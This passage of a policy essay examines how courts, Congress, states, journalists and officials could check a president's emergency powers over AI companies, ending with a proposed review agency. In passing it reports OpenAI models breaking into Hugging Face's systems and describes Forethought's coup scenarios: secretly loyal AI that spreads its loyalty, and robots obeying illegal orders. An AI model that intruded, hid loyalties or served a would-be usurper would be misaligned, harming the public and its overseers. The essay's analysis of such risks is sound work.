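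Milder measures are more likely to fall in the twilight zone, since Congress has said so little about AI. The Civitas Institute argues that the president currently has no legal basis for vetting models before release, and the Mercatus Center argues that parts of President Biden's AI order went beyond what the Defense Production Act allows. Both may be right, but Jackson expected the result in such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory, so a frightening Chinese advance would help the president in court.

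A late court victory is also less valuable when the government has seized an AI laboratory. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days and could return them much as he had found them. In the same time, officials in control of a laboratory could copy its models and question its staff, and its competitors could release better models.

### How war affects judges

Judges may also read the law differently when the country is in danger. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tested this in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, using every Supreme Court case about rights and liberties from 1941 to 2001. According to their summary, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, the Court decided 23 percent of these 3,344 cases during a war. They compared wartime cases with peacetime ones that were similar in other ways, such as how conservative the Court was and how the lower court had ruled.

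During a war, people who claimed a violation of their rights were about 10 percentage points less likely to win cases unrelated to the war. That is a large effect, since they have won about half the time since 1953. But the researchers found no effect in the 62 cases that arose from a war. They suggest that the justices decide these cases by asking whether Congress approved what the president did, as in the steel case, rather than by weighing rights against security.

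The second finding is less reassuring than it sounds. It rests on a comparison of only sixty-two cases, some of which the Court decided during a war and the rest afterwards. If the justices defer to the government in war-related cases whenever they hear them, this comparison would not reveal it.

Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, examined 2,193 Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 that involved the federal government. They treated the cases that the solicitor general, the government's chief advocate before the Court, argued in person as the ones that mattered most to the president. In these cases, the justices were 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government during a war if the dispute was about the meaning of a statute, but war made no difference if it was about the Constitution. The effect mostly disappeared once peace returned, which is evidence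 against the idea that war permanently increases judges' deference to presidents.

Most of the AI disputes of 2026 were at least partly about what statutes allow, such as the export control and procurement laws that officials used against Anthropic. Wartime presidents do best in disputes of this kind. But both studies cover wars in which American soldiers were fighting, so they don't show whether judges would defer as much because of a technological rivalry.

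### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected one of the broadest claims of emergency power any president has made. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to tax imports from nearly every country. His lawyers relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

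It is uncertain how much this would help an AI company. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it gives the executive a power of great economic and political importance. They said the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough and did not join that part of the opinion. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) therefore describes the doctrine as more tenuous than before.

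Roberts also stressed that the Constitution gives only Congress the power to tax. But presidents have some powers of their own over defense and foreign affairs, so an AI control that officials presented as a defense measure would be harder to defeat. The Fable user that sued over the model's withdrawal invoked the doctrine, according to Rasser, but no court ruled on its argument.

A president might still use the 1977 act against an AI company. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, he can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and several large AI companies have foreign investors. The act exempts informational materials, and a company could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers.

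The ruling came about a year after the first of the tariffs, when the government had collected more than $200 billion. Within hours the administration imposed new tariffs under a different statute, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That statute limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days, whereas Trump had claimed that the 1977 act set no limit. The Court made him use a power that Congress had restricted, which is a real gain. But in AI, several generations of models would be released during a one-year delay.

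### Congress

Congress can pass laws, withhold money and demand documents, but its members may not want to oppose a president in wartime. In *The Wartime President* (2013), William Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski argue that legislators weigh local interests against national ones, and that war makes national interests count for more. Because the whole country elects the president, legislators then move toward his position, even on domestic policy. The Second World War and the wars after September 11 moved them strongly in this direction. The Vietnam War and the Gulf War focused politics less on national concerns, and presidents gained only moderately from them.

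If this theory is right, the effect of AI rivalry depends on whether people associate it with local matters, such as a new data center or the closure of a local employer, or with national ones, such as a Chinese cyberattack on the power grid. Congress might therefore resist the president for years and then give way within weeks of a crisis.

A check can give way through a new law. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). This power could be useful, but it would also move a president's shutdown orders from Jackson's twilight zone to the category where presidential power is greatest.

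Legislators also struggle to get information, even from their own party's administration. Lawfare describes a Senate hearing at which the committee's senior Democrat asked for the legal basis for the Pentagon's shares in private companies. An official promised to pass on the request. When the Republican chairman asked how long an answer would take, the official declined to say.

Democratic control of both houses from January 2027 will change some of this. Committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. The majority can attach conditions to spending bills, which the president needs to keep the government running, and the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. An official who ignores a subpoena can keep Congress in court for years. AI companies usually have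 more reason to comply than officials do, so Congress may learn more about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models by questioning the developers who take part.

### State governments and competing companies

State governments can pass their own laws and sue the federal government. Twelve states were among the plaintiffs who successfully challenged the tariffs. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers, so some information would reach the public even if the federal government wanted none released. State and local governments also employ most American police officers, and the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order them to carry out its programs.

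A claim of national security weakens the states more than it weakens Congress, because the Constitution leaves defense and foreign relations almost entirely to the national government. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026), Arnold and Amdur argue on these grounds that Congress, not the states, must take the decisive action on AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* instead proposes dividing authority between Congress and the states step by step, which would keep states involved while Congress learns what needs a national rule. AI could still reduce the states' practical influence by doing work that a president now needs state employees to do.

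Competing companies check one another more effectively than they check the government. If one refuses a military request, the dispute may become public, as Anthropic's did, but another company may take the contract. Competition can even help the executive branch, as Amazon's report about Fable did. Rasser points out that the public never saw an independent test of Amazon's claim. Several developers are still better than one, because each employs people who could recognize a dangerous order or a false technical excuse.

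### Journalists and secret programs

American courts protect journalists quite strongly. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security. The government can still prosecute the people who leak. In June 2026 the government did not publish its letter to Anthropic, and the public learned its contents from Bloomberg.

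An earlier program shows how journalists, legislators and officials can each check a secret policy. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush ordered the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. A 1978 law required warrants and made its procedures the only lawful ones. The White House told only a few members of Congress about the program. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff.

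Justice Department officials did more. In March 2004 they decided that part of the program was illegal and refused to approve it. Bush renewed it with his White House counsel's signature instead, but changed it when the deputy attorney general and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of what Bush had done.

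The checks were slow and incomplete, but they had some effect because people inside the program understood it and objected. AI could make such programs harder to understand and let them run with fewer people.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked on national security at the White House, describes the first problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are a black box to the public because they work in secret. When they use AI, they add a second black box inside the first, since even the people who run an AI system often can't explain how it reached a result.

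An intelligence agency could use AI to choose which Americans to investigate as possible Chinese agents. Outside the agency, only people with security clearances would know that the system existed. A senator with a clearance could ask why it picked a certain engineer, but the official in charge might only be able to say that the system gave the engineer a high score. The senator would be unable to tell whether the score reflected evidence of spying or the engineer's frequent calls to relatives in Shanghai.

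Judges would have the same difficulty. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that agencies increasingly rely on AI to make and carry out policy, while judicial review is still designed for decisions made by a human official who can give reasons for them. An AI system can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer.

AI can also make oversight easier in one respect. An agency can record everything an AI system reads and does, and inspectors can rerun the system on altered cases, for example by changing only the engineer's birthplace. Nobody can do that with a human investigator. Inspectors would need the skill to test the system and access to it, which agencies have reason to deny them.

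### Officials who can refuse

A president who wants something illegal done usually needs many people to do it. Suppose an order requires 200 people and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing openly or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance falls to about 18 percent.

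The first figure is too high for most real offices, because fear or loyalty can silence everyone at once. Copies of an AI model are even less independent than colleagues. They have the same training, so if one copy would obey an order, the others probably would too, and a thousand copies would offer little more protection than one.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to him, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to systems they helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or design weapons. All three require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

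Rivalry matters most for the first of these. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with another country leads the armed forces to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the armed forces buy the robots.

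### Remedies and a determined president

A limit on presidential power is most valuable if it still works when a president tries to escape it. Expiry dates work poorly when a president can use a similar power under another law, as the replacement tariffs showed. Congress can forbid such substitutes by making one procedure the only lawful one. Bush ignored a rule of that kind, but it gave his own officials a strong reason to object.

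Statutory thresholds limit a president only if they are precise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which the duties to evaluate models depend on "severe risk", a term the framework doesn't define. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the incidents that companies must report still have no settled definition. A vague threshold leaves the decision to the officials it should restrain. A numerical one, such as the amount of computation used in training, is harder to reinterpret but soon goes out of date, so Congress would have to revise it often.

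A legal right to information does little to help legislators with security clearances check a hostile president unless it gives them access to the AI systems themselves, not just briefings. Rockefeller's letter shows that they also need technical staff. Even with both, legislators who may not speak publicly can do little unless the program needs their approval for funding.

Published rules would make unequal treatment easier to prove. Conner found that outsiders did not know whether the government's unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with other foreign governments. Publishing the rules wouldn't prevent informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, but a company could point out that the rules did not require what officials asked for.

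Buying military AI from several suppliers makes it less likely that one company's hidden instructions would affect every system, but it does not restrain a president who commands all the systems. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would be the most direct replacement for officials who refuse them. But someone has to decide what is unlawful. A system that deferred to the president's lawyers would have accepted the White House counsel's signature in 2004. A safer system would refuse a short list of clear violations, such as using force to prevent an election or disobeying a final court judgment. The president could still order engineers to retrain it, so changing the list should require the consent of people the president can't dismiss. Independent experts should also test the system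 for secret loyalties.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It thinks the safeguards would still help, partly because removing some of them requires another party's consent, and partly because a leader may never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity.

### Rasser's graduated powers

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, combined several of these remedies in July 2026. He wants Congress to create an independent agency, built on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that would review frontier models in the 30 days before release and match its response to the danger:

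| What the agency finds | What it can require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in the risk of misuse | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more detailed records |
| A dangerous capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

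If a threat were credible and urgent, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before issuing a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and issued a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result, and Congress would have to renew the agency periodically. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have tested the model and only have to check one specific claim.

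In June 2026 such an agency could have told Anthropic to repair Fable's safeguards and watch for misuse while customers kept using it. The proposal also deals well with rivalry, since predictable reviews would drive fewer foreign customers toward Chinese models than sudden shutdowns would. The existing center is far too small for the job. It has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, although it has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

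The weakest part is the agency's independence. Rasser would give its leaders fixed terms, but Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 despite a law protecting them. Court review and automatic expiry are stronger checks, because a president can't remove them by replacing the agency's leaders. But he could bypass the agency and send another export control letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to say that the new procedure is the only way to take a model off the market. A president who used another law would be defying Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.
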